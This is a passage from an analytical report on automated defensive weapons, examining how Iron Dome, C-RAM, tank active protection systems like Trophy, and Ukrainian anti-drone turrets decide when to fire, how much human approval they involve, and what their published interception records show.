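An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control center in a trailer, and three or four launchers with 20 interceptors each. The radar detects a launch and tracks the rocket, and the computer predicts where it will land. If that point is in a protected area, the computer looks for a way to intercept the rocket. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the computer compares more than 800 possible solutions for each rocket within a few seconds and accounts for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. The interceptor flies toward the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes beside it.

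Iron Dome's computer ignores rockets headed for open ground. Levin's team chose this approach because the Israeli military had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt people. In the 2014 war, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells, of which around 800 threatened populated areas. At $50,000 per interceptor, ignoring the other 3,700 would have saved about $185 million.

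Without air resistance, the prediction is school physics. Let h be the rocket's height, u its forward speed and w its upward speed. The time until it lands on level ground is

t = (w + √(w² + 2gh)) / g

and it lands a distance u × t ahead. For a rocket at 2,000 meters, moving forward at 300 m/s and upward at 100 m/s, the square root is about 222, so t = 322 / 9.81, or about 33 seconds. The rocket lands about 9.8 km away. The table shows how far a 1 percent error in each measurement moves that point.

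| Measurement | Size of the error | Shift in the landing point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward speed | 3 m/s | About 100 m |
| Upward speed | 1 m/s | About 44 m |
| Height | 20 m | About 27 m |

An error of 100 meters can put the predicted landing point on the wrong side of a town's edge. The error shrinks as the rocket falls. With 10 seconds left, a velocity error of 3 m/s shifts the prediction by only 30 meters. But an interceptor needs time to reach its target, so the computer can't wait for the most accurate estimate.

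Drag matters much more. If drag reduced the forward speed by 2 m/s every second, the rocket in the example would land about a kilometer short. The actual deceleration depends on the rocket's shape and weight and on the density of the air, so the computer has to know the type of rocket or estimate the drag from how quickly the tracked rocket slows down. Homemade rockets also wobble, which makes their drag less regular.

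Defenders can't predict a single landing point for a rocket that can steer. A sideways acceleration of just 1 m/s² over the last 20 seconds moves it 200 meters, so they have to treat a whole area as its possible target and fire at rockets they could otherwise have ignored.

For unguided rockets, this test is much safer for friendly aircraft than the one Phalanx uses. A jet returning to its carrier can fly the same path as a sea-skimming missile, but it doesn't follow the arc of a falling object for long. The advantage disappears when Iron Dome engages drones, which fly more like aircraft.

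The test also relies on a map of protected areas. People draw it before any rocket is in the air, and so decide which areas the battery will leave undefended.

### What the operators do

According to a July 2018 account in Moment, Levin's team gave the decision to fire entirely to the computer because there would be less than 15 seconds to respond to rockets from Gaza. Five soldiers would monitor the battery from the trailer, but they would not have time to press a button.

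In other accounts, a soldier approves the launch. The undated Defense Update article describes a computer that suggests an interception and fires once the operator agrees. The operator can also pick a different plan or a particular launcher. In Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, written after January 2019, an operator called Elisha describes having to decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down. The article adds that soldiers always make the final decision and push the firing switch.

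Legal scholars also disagree about how much control Iron Dome's operators have. In *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) write that such systems can engage targets "without human interference". They cite Michael Schmitt, who in 2013 classed Iron Dome as "human-supervised", which would let the operator veto an engagement. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, written after the 2014 war, calls it "human-in-the-loop", which normally means that a person approves each target.

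Some of these differences may be due to mode or date. Levin described a design from before 2011, and Elisha described service at least eight years later. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* reports that most of the process is automatic, which fits either account of the last step.

A false alarm on the night of March 25, 2018, gives a better idea of what approval could involve. During a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza, Iron Dome's computer mistook machine-gun fire for rockets heading toward the Israeli community of Zikim. The batteries launched about 20 interceptors according to Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, or 10 according to Ahronheim's (2018) *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*. Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, who commanded Israel's air defenses, denied that there had been human error or a malfunction. The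 military had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. Bullets follow ballistic arcs, as rockets do, which may explain why the test of motion failed to exclude them.

Haimovitch told reporters that there were five seconds in which "we needed to decide", according to Ynet's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. That wording suggests human approval, but approving 20 interceptors one by one in five seconds would have left soldiers a quarter of a second for each. More plausibly, one approval covered several launches, or the batteries fired automatically and "we" meant the air defense force as a whole.

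Even a soldier who presses the switch may contribute little judgment. When Lapidot (2016) asked how much leeway operators have, the answer was that the commander has "full operational discretion" within the policy for his area, and that he intercepts a target once it meets the criteria. This is closer to applying a rule than to exercising discretion. Elisha's reason for keeping a person involved is that the radar wouldn't detect a child who might be playing on open ground outside a town, but a soldier in a trailer probably wouldn't see the child either.

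The false alarm had consequences beyond the wasted interceptors. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions, apparently because the army believed the gunfire had been aimed at Israel. The tank fire was a separate human decision, but it shows how a defensive system's error can contribute to an attack. A similar but smaller incident had occurred in November 2015, when gunfire in Gaza set off a newly upgraded battery, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The interceptor had no target and exploded in midair.

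When Iron Dome is used against rockets, it meets the conditions that the target be an object and the purpose be defense. Operators can apparently intervene, though perhaps too late to stop the first launch. They have very little time to approve an interception near Gaza and more when rockets come from farther away. Iron Dome meets the condition on area and duration least well, since a battery can protect a medium-sized city and may stay on alert for months.

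### Interception rates and their critics

Israeli officials claim very high success rates, but these count only the rockets that the system predicted would hit a protected area.

| Fighting | Claimed rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | About 85% | 400 threatening rockets |
| Summer 2014 | About 90% | 735 of around 800 |
| August 2022 | 97% | Rockets threatening populated areas |

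The 2012 and 2014 figures come from CSIS, and the 2022 figure from The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*. Destroying a harmless rocket that the computer wrongly predicted would hit a town raises the interception rate without making anyone safer. The rate may also leave out dangerous rockets that the computer wrongly predicted would land in a field.

Theodore Postol, a missile defense specialist at MIT, argued that the system was far less effective. According to Defense One's *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* (2014), he reasoned that an interceptor has to meet a rocket head-on to destroy its warhead, because a hit from behind damages only the empty motor tube and the warhead still falls and explodes. From videos of the interceptors' paths, he concluded that only about 20 percent of the engagements with Grad rockets, a common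 type, were head-on. JTA (2014) reports that he credited Israel's low casualties to shelters, early warning and the small size of Hamas's rockets.

The videos are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Jewish Journal, which defends the official figures, points out that none of Postol's images show the targeted rocket. It also reports that Richard Lloyd, a fellow critic, estimated the success rate from the same footage at 30 to 40 percent, almost eight times Postol's figure, which implies that Postol's was about 5 percent. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) calls the critics' methods crude, but acknowledges that the military's raw data are classified, so outsiders can't confirm the official rates either.

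An interception rate of 5 percent would mean that about 760 warheads got through to populated areas in 2014. That would be hard to hide, although Richemond-Barak and Feinberg note that Israel generally kept its media from publishing where rockets had landed.

Insurance claims offer a more independent check. According to The Conversation, Israelis filed 6.7 property damage claims per rocket in the 2006 war, before Iron Dome was deployed, then 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. Supporters treated the decline as proof of success, though the 2006 rockets came from Lebanon and carried warheads about twice as large as the average from Gaza. The Gaza fighting of 2008 and 2009, also before Iron Dome, is a fairer baseline and produced 2.4 claims per rocket. Compared with that figure, Iron Dome made no visible difference in 2012, but claims per rocket had halved by 2014.

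Shelters cannot explain that halving, because they protect people, not buildings. Worse aim by the attackers might explain part of it. The evidence suggests that Iron Dome was stopping many rockets by 2014 and that the 5 percent estimate was much too low, but it can't confirm a figure as high as 90 percent.

### Performance from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Iron Dome failed to stop most of the rockets it should have intercepted in an opening barrage from Gaza. The Jewish Press (2023) reported that the Israeli Air Force blamed a technical error and fixed it before later barrages the same day. The attacks wounded three foreign workers in Sderot.

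On October 7, 2023, Hamas began its attack on Israel with several thousand rockets. Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* gives a reported interception rate of about 90 percent, but Fortune (2023) judged that a cheap, crude weapon had defeated an expensive one. Both can be true, because a high interception rate still lets many rockets through when the attack is large enough. If Hamas fired 3,000 rockets and a third of them threatened towns, the defenders faced 1,000 targets, while ten batteries with three full launchers each hold a total of 600 interceptors. Even with enough interceptors to stop 90 percent of those targets, 100 rockets would get through.

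In a very large barrage, faster decisions may help little, because the defenders may run out of loaded interceptors before they run out of time to decide. Reuters quotes an Israeli specialist who says that an Iron Dome launcher can fire all 20 of its interceptors in about 10 seconds, and Israel Today notes that reloading takes some minutes.

Israel's Ministry of Defense says in *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* that the system intercepted thousands of rockets, drones and other threats during the war that followed. This total does not show what share of threats Iron Dome intercepted. When Hezbollah joined the war with Iran in March 2026, it attacked with rockets and drones. In *Lasers against Hezbollah*, Lappin quotes an unnamed Western observer who thought Iron Dome was handling these attacks well, including drones it was not designed to stop.

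### Iron Beam

Israel developed the Iron Beam laser partly to solve the problems of cost and ammunition. It has a planned range of up to 10 km and should destroy rockets, mortar shells and drones for a few shekels a shot. The beam has to stay on one point of the target long enough to burn through it, so a single laser can't engage a whole barrage at once.

Reports conflict on whether Iron Beam is operational. In September 2025, the Defense Ministry announced that it was, and the military received its first system that December. In March 2026, Republic World's *Israel Deploys Iron Beam for the First Time, Intercepts Hezbollah Rockets* reported its first use in combat based on a video posted on X, but the military had not confirmed this. In August, Zomer (2026), in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*, quoted a senior defense official as saying that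 the military still had only one system and that it was not yet operational.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, from November 2026, reports good progress on building more of the lasers and says the air force has explained that it needs 14 batteries to make a significant difference. The best evidence that such lasers work in combat comes from smaller, related versions, which shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024.

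Firing a laser at machine-gun fire by mistake would waste far less money than firing 20 interceptors, and no interceptors would fall to the ground. Cheaper mistakes could make commanders more willing to leave a laser in automatic mode, even if operators had at least as much time to decide.

### C-RAM: an automatic gun with a person added

The US Army brought Phalanx ashore in 2005 to protect bases in Iraq, and later used it in Afghanistan. Army radars give the gun's crew information about incoming rockets and shells. The US Army's *Base defense a joint effort* describes soldiers working with Navy technicians who knew the gun from ships. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012) adds that hired civilians, usually retired sailors, often operated and maintained the gun.

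The gun can fire without approval at sea, but on land an operator had to approve the engagement, and the crew had to make sure that the line of fire was clear of air traffic. These checks were needed because helicopters and transport aircraft constantly take off and land at a base within the gun's reach, and the naval gun does not recognize identification friend or foe (IFF) replies. Bullets that missed would also fall on the base or on nearby homes.

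This greatly changes the threshold for firing, F / (F + M), which was about 5 percent for USS Stark. Suppose a helicopter carries 12 people and one mortar shell in ten kills somebody. Shooting down the helicopter by mistake would kill 12 people (F), and failing to stop a shell would kill 0.1 on average (M), so the crew should be more than 99 percent sure before firing. Checking the airspace is an easy way to get closer to that certainty. Iron Dome's false alarm in 2018 mostly cost money, which helps explain why Haimovitch was willing to accept it.

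Approval takes up some of the time available, but the crew has more warning than a shell's short range suggests. The shell climbs high enough for radar to detect it and is slower than an anti-ship missile. Without drag, a shell fired at 45 degrees over a distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds. From 4 km away, that is about 29 seconds, of which the last 9 are within the gun's effective range of 1.5 km. If the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, the crew has about 15 seconds before the shell comes within that range, so an approval that takes 5 seconds does not reduce the time for firing.

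Fired from 1 km away, the same shell lands in 14 seconds and is within the gun's range throughout. Tracking and approval would take 10 of those seconds, and the gun fires 75 fewer rounds for every second of delay.

The land gun uses different ammunition from the naval gun to reduce the risk to people below. The naval gun fires solid metal bullets, while the land gun fires M940 rounds, which contain explosive and blow up in the air if they miss, so small fragments fall instead of whole bullets. Some danger remains. If one round in 100 failed to explode, a three-second burst would still drop about two live rounds. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* lists fewer worries about civilian casualties on land among the advantages of replacing the gun with a laser.

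Iron Dome has a similar problem. Its interceptors explode near their targets, and the falling debris can still do considerable damage, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. Defense Update reports that the computer tries to choose an interception point outside the protected area. This moves the debris away from the town, but it could still fall on people elsewhere.

C-RAM's published combat results are modest. When militants fired five rockets at Kabul airport in August 2021, the gun stopped one, three landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without hurting anyone, according to Defense Daily. The gun therefore stopped 20 percent of all the rockets, or 50 percent of those heading for the airfield. Israel uses the second method, counting only rockets heading for its towns. In March 2026, the gun defended the US embassy in Baghdad against drones. Army Recognition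 writes that it can detect, track and engage threats autonomously, but does not say whether the crew let it do so.

When used against rockets and shells, C-RAM meets the conditions on target, purpose and area, and an operator can stop it. It often fails the condition that there is no time for approval, because its crews managed to approve fire in time.

The comparison with ships suggests that the decision to allow automatic fire depends on more than speed. A Phalanx crew at sea has about a minute after the radar detects a subsonic missile, roughly twice the mortar shell's entire flight time in the example. Yet the gun at sea has an automatic mode for such missiles, while on land a person approved the shot. Part of the difference is that faster missiles and large raids give a ship much less time. The rest probably comes from the consequences of each kind of mistake, because a missile can cripple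 a ship, while a gun firing over a busy base can easily kill more people than the shell it was meant to stop.

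## Active protection on tanks: interception in a fraction of a second

An active protection system is point defense for a single armored vehicle. Hard-kill systems fire something at an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile in the last meters of its flight, while soft-kill systems jam or confuse its guidance. A tank crew may have only a fraction of a second to approve fire, while a C-RAM crew often has several seconds. SIPRI counted 17 hard-kill models in 2017, all designed to go from detection to firing without human involvement.

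### From radar contact to interception

The most widely used system is Trophy, made by Rafael, which also developed Iron Dome. According to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*, four radar antennas around the turret watch every direction. The computer measures an approaching object's speed and course and calculates whether it will hit the vehicle. If so, one of two rotating launchers turns toward the threat and fires a tight pattern of explosively formed penetrators, small metal slugs that an explosive charge shapes and throws at high speed. Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025) explains that the slugs break up the threat and may set off its warhead away from the vehicle. The launcher then reloads.

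The hit calculation needs precise measurements. Suppose someone fires a rocket from 60 meters away at the front of a tank 3.7 meters wide. If the rocket's course is 1 degree off center, it passes about 1 meter (60 × sin 1°) from the middle of the tank and hits it. At 2 degrees off, it passes 2.1 meters from the middle and just misses.

Near Gaza in March 2011, Trophy correctly did not fire at a missile that was going to miss. It still gave the crew the shooter's position, and they fired back. The defensive system therefore also helps its crew attack, though a person decides whether to fire.

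Other systems follow the same sequence with different equipment. Drozd, a Soviet system from the late 1970s, reacted only to objects flying at 70 to 700 meters per second. It covered just the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side. Arena, a later Russian system, fires a charge that explodes near the threat. Iron Fist, another Israeli system, launches an explosive projectile to destroy the threat or knock it off course.

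A successful interception can still damage the vehicle, because pieces of the warhead keep flying. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found in *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* that the armor of the US Abrams tank could absorb this debris. The debris is a bigger problem for lighter vehicles. When the Army tested the Iron Curtain system on its wheeled Stryker, DOT&E found that even successful interceptions regularly damaged the armor.

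### Less time than a human reaction

A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 meters per second covers 60 meters in 0.2 seconds. An alert person needs about that long just to press a button when a light comes on, without judging anything. The table assumes the system must intercept the threat 20 meters from the tank and that missiles fly at 200 meters per second.

| Threat | Fired from | Time to impact | Time to interception point |
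| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket | 60 m | 0.20 s | 0.13 s |
| Rocket | 100 m | 0.33 s | 0.27 s |
| Missile | 400 m | 2.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Missile | 4,000 m | 20 s | 19.9 s |

Some active protection systems react too slowly to stop shots fired from very close range. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* quotes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop an RPG-7, a common rocket, only if it was fired from at least 30 to 100 meters away. A rocket flying at 100 to 330 meters per second would cover that distance in 300 milliseconds. The same estimate gives 400 meters for a typical anti-tank missile, which is harder to explain, because a missile flying at 200 meters per second covers only 60 meters in that time. The budget office may have assumed a much faster missile or allowed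 for further delays.

SIPRI writes that there is far too little time for a person to authorize or supervise an engagement. This is clearly true of a rocket fired across a street, but less obvious for a missile fired from 4 kilometers away. A crew with 20 seconds could approve a shot if the tank's radar detected the missile early enough, though how early Trophy's radar detects missiles is not public. But the same tank may face both threats, and a crew that has to approve every shot has no defense against a rocket fired at close range.

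In practice, the crew decides only whether to have the system on. SIPRI notes that people inside the vehicle can override it or shut it down, but once it has begun to intercept a close shot, they can't realistically stop it.

### The combat record

The 2006 war in Lebanon explains Israel's interest in Trophy. Anti-tank missiles hit about 50 Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20 of them, causing 23 crew casualties, according to the Congressional Research Service. Israel began installing Trophy in late 2010, and the system made its first combat interception near Gaza on March 1, 2011.

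No Israeli tank was confirmed lost in the 2014 Gaza war. Seven soldiers died when a rocket-propelled grenade hit their older M113 personnel carrier. The contrast with 2006 is evidence that Trophy works, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to Trophy. Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza instead of Hezbollah in Lebanon, and an assessment that the Congressional Research Service quotes also credits thick armor and heavy Israeli fire against missile teams.

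Published claims about Trophy's performance in the war that began in October 2023 come mainly from the companies selling it. Calibre Defence reports that a representative of EuroTrophy, the joint venture that sells Trophy in Europe, described a "very high interception rate" without giving a number. A Rafael representative said Trophy had handled short-range attacks in Gaza and long-range missiles in the north very well, but the company had needed to adjust it during the war. *Trophy vehicle defense system gets top attack upgrade* (Greenberg, 2024) reports Rafael's claim of 90 percent effectiveness, but not which attacks the company counted.

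Even if Trophy stops 90 percent of rockets, a tank can't rely on it indefinitely. If each interception is independent, the chance of stopping ten rockets in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An attacker can also try to make the system engage a decoy. The Russian RPG-30 fires a small decoy rocket a fraction of a second before the main one.

### American tests and wider adoption

US tests are more independent of Rafael, though the early ones were less so. The Army and Marine Corps held 46 live-fire tests of Trophy in 2017, and DOT&E found that it could stop two of the three classes of threat tested. But the program manager changed or dropped tests in which Rafael didn't expect the interception to succeed. DOT&E judged the results to be probably optimistic.

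Later tests were more realistic. By September 2019, the Army and Marine Corps had completed another 62 tests, some with rain, background clutter or concrete walls. DOT&E reports that the Army had also trained its staff to use Trophy without the contractor's help. After 39 more tests in 2022, DOT&E still wrote only that Trophy stopped "most" threats in basic range conditions, and the detailed assessment is classified.

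The Army decided to buy Trophy for four armored brigades before the more realistic tests began. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* reports that as late as 2021 the Army had not documented any operational requirements for the system, which made it harder to judge whether Trophy was good enough. American tanks don't normally carry Trophy in peacetime. hirado.hu's *Új védelmi rendszert kapnak a Leopard tankok* (2026) reports that the Army keeps the kits as additional wartime equipment.

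Iron Fist had more trouble at first on the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. In 2018, its interceptors often failed to explode and its launcher lost power. An Army release, *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems* (Dunn, 2023), describes "significantly improved results" in 2022. DOT&E agreed that the system had improved that year but still found deficiencies. The Army kept buying it, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Selects Israeli Iron Fist Active Protection System* (2026) reports a $228 million contract for the Bradley fleet.

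Trophy is becoming standard on new Leopard 2 tanks in Europe. Shephard's *Active protection systems*, an article produced in partnership with Rafael, reports that Germany has ordered 123 sets and that Croatia, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and the Netherlands are also buying it.

### People beside the tank

The main danger is to people outside the vehicle. Infantry often walk beside tanks, especially in towns, and civilians may be in the same streets. An interception sends metal outward at high speed and can set off the incoming warhead.

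The Congressional Research Service quotes the budget office's warning that automatic launch makes this risk more worrying. The United States and Israel have tended to choose interceptors that reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Trophy's narrow pattern of slugs should endanger fewer people than a charge that throws fragments in all directions.

No official danger distance for Trophy appears to be public. The Army measured how fragments might injure soldiers on foot in seven of the 2017 tests, but DOT&E's public summary does not give the results. A Czech article, Centrum.cz's *Aktivní ochrana tanků*, puts the interception 10 to 30 meters from the tank, though it is weak evidence. If the figure is right, soldiers at a normal walking distance from the vehicle could be between the launcher and the rocket.

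The 2006 figures amount to about 0.46 crew casualties per hit, so a system that stops 90 percent of hits prevents about 0.4 casualties per rocket. By this rough calculation, leaving automatic fire on makes sense if each interception injures fewer than 0.4 people outside on average. The threshold is somewhat higher if an unopposed hit would have injured some of those people anyway. The risk is far below that level on an empty road but could exceed it in a crowded street. The calculation counts soldiers and civilians alike, although the law of war treats harm to them differently.

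One remedy is to switch the system off when soldiers or civilians are close, but the Congressional Research Service warns that this could make it less useful. People are most likely to be nearby in towns, where attackers can also fire from the shortest distances.

A more precise remedy is to switch off protection on only one side. In 2022, senior sergeants who tried Iron Fist said the Bradley's commander should be able to put selected protection zones on standby while soldiers climb in and out. Like the safe arc of a ship's gun, this leaves a gap in the defense. Soldiers leave a Bradley through the rear, so the vehicle would be unprotected from behind when they are most exposed there.

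How often crews take either precaution is unknown. SIPRI found little information about the rules armies use. It cites a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but Israel counted only a little over a dozen interceptions that summer. Even if 12 interceptions in a row harm no civilians, the true rate could plausibly be above 20 percent.

### Drones and the speed gate

Active protection systems ignore objects below a minimum speed, which keeps them from firing at most harmless objects but also lets many drones through. In October 2023, Hamas damaged several Israeli tanks by dropping grenades from small quadcopters, possibly because the tanks' Trophy system filtered out such slow objects. Ukraine and Russia have since used large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a vehicle through an onboard camera.

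Trophy's speed limits are secret, so the table uses Drozd's and compares them with an invented lower limit. The speeds are typical values, except for the grenade's, which is calculated as √(2gh) for a 100-meter fall without air resistance.

| Object | Speed | Passes at 70–700 m/s | Passes at 15–700 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running person | 8 m/s | No | No |
| Bird | 20 m/s | No | Yes |
| Motorcyclist | 22 m/s | No | Yes |
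| Thrown stone | 25 m/s | No | Yes |
| FPV drone | 35 m/s | No | Yes |
| Dropped grenade | 44 m/s | No | Yes |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 300 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Rifle bullet | 850 m/s | No | No |

Lowering the limit far enough to include drones therefore also includes birds, stones and motorcyclists, though not people on foot. The system could ignore slow objects unless they come from well above the horizon, but this would exclude low-flying drones as well as motorcyclists. It could also use the size of the radar echo, though a small drone and a large bird may produce similar echoes. Each false alarm fires an interceptor, which endangers people nearby as much as one fired at a real threat.

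In October 2024, Rafael presented an upgrade against drones and attacks from above but declined to tell Greenberg how it worked. Its representative later told Calibre Defence that the upgrade required new software and minor hardware changes, but Defence Industry Europe's *Enhanced version of Trophy APS enters the European market* describes it as software only. In one test, Trophy intercepted a large jet-powered drone in a nearly vertical dive. A diving jet is probably much faster than a quadcopter, so this test is weak evidence about slow drones, for which the speed gate matters most.

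A version of Trophy shown in Paris in June 2026 adds eight small interceptor drones on the turret and a new radar designed to track many slow objects, according to hirado.hu. Trophy's original launchers still handle rockets and missiles, and a remotely operated gun can receive target data. The explosive launchers could therefore keep the old speed gate. There would also be more time for human approval, since a drone flying at 35 meters per second takes about 14 seconds to cover 500 meters. The published description doesn't make clear whether a crew member approves the launch of an interceptor drone.

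Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has also added artificial intelligence to Trophy's detection and decision-making. If a trained classifier replaces part of the speed check, Trophy will become harder to test, because it will rely less on a simple rule about motion like the one that makes Phalanx easy to test.

Russia is using an updated Arena-M against drones in Ukraine, but the results are unclear. *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, acknowledges that no summary data exist yet. Novinky's *Rusko vylepšilo protidronovou obranu tanků, na průlom to nestačilo* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed one tank that carried it, though they needed more drones to do so. Russia is working to increase the number of interceptors from 12 to 36, according to Militarnyi's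 *Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions*.

### Why so few people object

Against rockets and missiles, active protection meets the conditions on target and purpose, and it meets the condition on time when the shot comes from close range. The area it covers is small but moves with the tank, and the system may stay on for hours. An operator can switch it off but usually can't stop an interception in progress. Lack of time is a weaker argument for automatic fire against slow drones.

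Despite this minimal control, the system avoids the mistake behind the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns. Those crews had to judge whether an aircraft was hostile, whereas a tank's computer only has to calculate whether a rocket will hit the tank, because even a friendly rocket on that course is worth stopping. A piloted aircraft is also unlikely to be mistaken for a small object about to strike the turret at 300 meters per second.

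Trophy also resembles weapons that critics of autonomy treat as less troubling. In *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes older sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive, located with their operators and limited to fixed types of target. Trophy largely fits that description, although it moves with the tank.

The more persistent objections have come from soldiers and weapons testers, who worry about fragments and reliability. Before the United States bought Trophy, SIPRI reported that the American military was concerned about the danger to civilians and friendly forces. Outsiders would have trouble documenting that harm, since an interceptor and the rocket it destroys explode almost together, and an injured bystander may not know which one caused the wound. The lack of objection from outsiders may therefore be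 partly due to a lack of information, as well as to the system's narrow task.

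## Automatic defense against drones

Small drones are a hard case for automatic fire. Most fly slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, and many move like birds, hobby drones or light aircraft. But an attacker can send hundreds in a night, which may be more than the available operators can handle. Ukraine has automated most of the work of shooting them down, though according to most accounts a person still gives the order to fire.

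### Why motion is no longer enough

Phalanx's motion test works badly for drones, as the rough values below show. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears on radar, and it can change tenfold as the object turns.

| Object | Speed | Radar cross-section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large bird | 15–20 m/s | About 0.01 m² |
| Small quadcopter | 10–20 m/s | About 0.01 m² |
| Shahed attack drone | 50 m/s | 0.01–0.1 m² |
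| Light aircraft | 50–60 m/s | 1–3 m² |
| Jet-powered attack drone | 140 m/s | About 0.1 m² |

Speed and size together still distinguish some of these objects. A Shahed, the propeller-driven drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, is faster than a bird and usually looks smaller than a light aircraft. But a quadcopter can match a bird in both speed and size, and a hostile quadcopter may be the same model as a hobbyist's.

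Radar also gives less warning of small objects, because its detection range grows with the fourth root of an object's radar cross-section. A radar that detects a light aircraft at 30 km would detect a drone with a hundredth of the aircraft's cross-section at about 9.5 km. A more sensitive radar would detect the drone farther away, but it would also pick up more birds.

### What other sensors add

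Cheap microphones can pick up a drone's engine, and NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) encourages allies to adopt them. But they can't aim a gun, because sound from 3.4 km away takes ten seconds to arrive, and a Shahed moves 500 meters in that time. Radio receivers detect the signals between a drone and its pilot, but they miss drones that follow a preset route or are steered through a fiber-optic cable.

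Cameras also show a target's shape, which software can learn to recognize from examples. A Shahed is about 2.5 meters across, so at 2 km it spans about 14 pixels in a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 10-degree view. A bird with a one-meter wingspan looks just as wide at 800 meters, so the software has to tell the two apart by a few pixels of outline and the way they move.

A system that requires two sensors to agree raises fewer false alarms but also misses more drones. Suppose each sensor flags one bird in 100 as a drone and detects 90 percent of drones. If their errors are independent, both sensors will flag one bird in 10,000 and detect 81 percent of drones. In practice the errors are probably related, since a small, distant drone is hard for any sensor to detect.

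No independently measured error rates for Ukraine's automated turrets or interceptors appear to be public, although NATO recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises to check sensor performance.

Even perfect recognition would show only what an object is, not who sent it. This matters a great deal for a common quadcopter, which either side might fly, but hardly matters for a Shahed over Kyiv, because its shape is strong evidence that it is Russian.

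### Ukraine's gun turrets

Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a motorized mount, with sensors and software that aim it. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) gives a price of $150,000 per turret and recommends that the Army adopt similar weapons.

BBC News Ukraine reporters visited the turrets in Kyiv and their underground control post for *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026). The turret finds a drone, calculates its path and turns the gun by itself, and an operator tens of kilometers away confirms the shot with one button. But the reporters saw operators steering guns onto targets with game joysticks, so aiming may be less automatic than this description suggests.

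The software has to aim ahead of the drone. A bullet needs about 1.1 seconds to cover 1 km, even without air resistance. A Shahed crossing in front of the gun moves 56 meters in that time, and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h moves about 155 meters. If a drone flies straight at the gun, the software barely has to aim ahead. This may be why Yuriy Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* that the turret works when the angle of approach is suitable.

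The time available depends on the gun's range, which Ihnat put at a little over 1 km. Carmine Sky, the private company that operates the turrets, claims 2 km in clear weather and 500 meters in fog.

| Range | Time to cross it at 50 m/s | Time to cross it at 140 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 km | 40 s | 14 s |
| 1 km | 20 s | 7 s |
| 500 m | 10 s | 3.6 s |

Reports conflict on who decides to fire. VietTimes' *"Thợ săn bầu trời" Sky Sentinel* quotes the developers as saying that the turret does everything automatically, including firing. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* similarly paraphrases Ihnat as saying that turrets can open fire without direct operator intervention. But UA.News' *A laser designed to shoot down Russian Shahed drones* (2026), relaying the BBC's report, says that the turret needs approval from both the Air Command and the duty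 officer.

These accounts are compatible if the software can fire by itself but the rules in Kyiv forbid it. The BBC's account is the best evidence of actual practice, because its reporters saw the control post. It is still unclear whether the Air Command approves firing at each drone separately or at a whole raid. If it approves a whole raid, the operator's button press is the only approval given for each target.

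A similar turret is in use at the front. Censor.NET's *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use* reports that more than 10 units have it and that its operator also confirms by pressing one button. It can shoot down fiber-optic drones, which jamming can't stop.

No independent source has confirmed the results. Carmine Sky claims that its turrets destroyed dozens of targets in 2026, including a few cruise missiles, though the BBC attributes the cruise missile hits largely to luck. Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* quotes Ihnat as confirming kills of jet-powered drones. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine deploys experimental laser air defense system in Kyiv*, the Defense Ministry had counted more than 60 targets for all private air defense units by October 14. That total includes units with interceptor drones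 and omits the number of drones that the turrets fired at and missed.

Bullets that miss fall in the city, and Carmine Sky urges people to take shelter when the turrets are working. It considers lasers safer, and in November it put one called Blysk on duty in Kyiv. Blysk is a 4-kilowatt laser, compared with 100 kilowatts for Israel's Iron Beam, and had no confirmed kills when the BBC reported on it.

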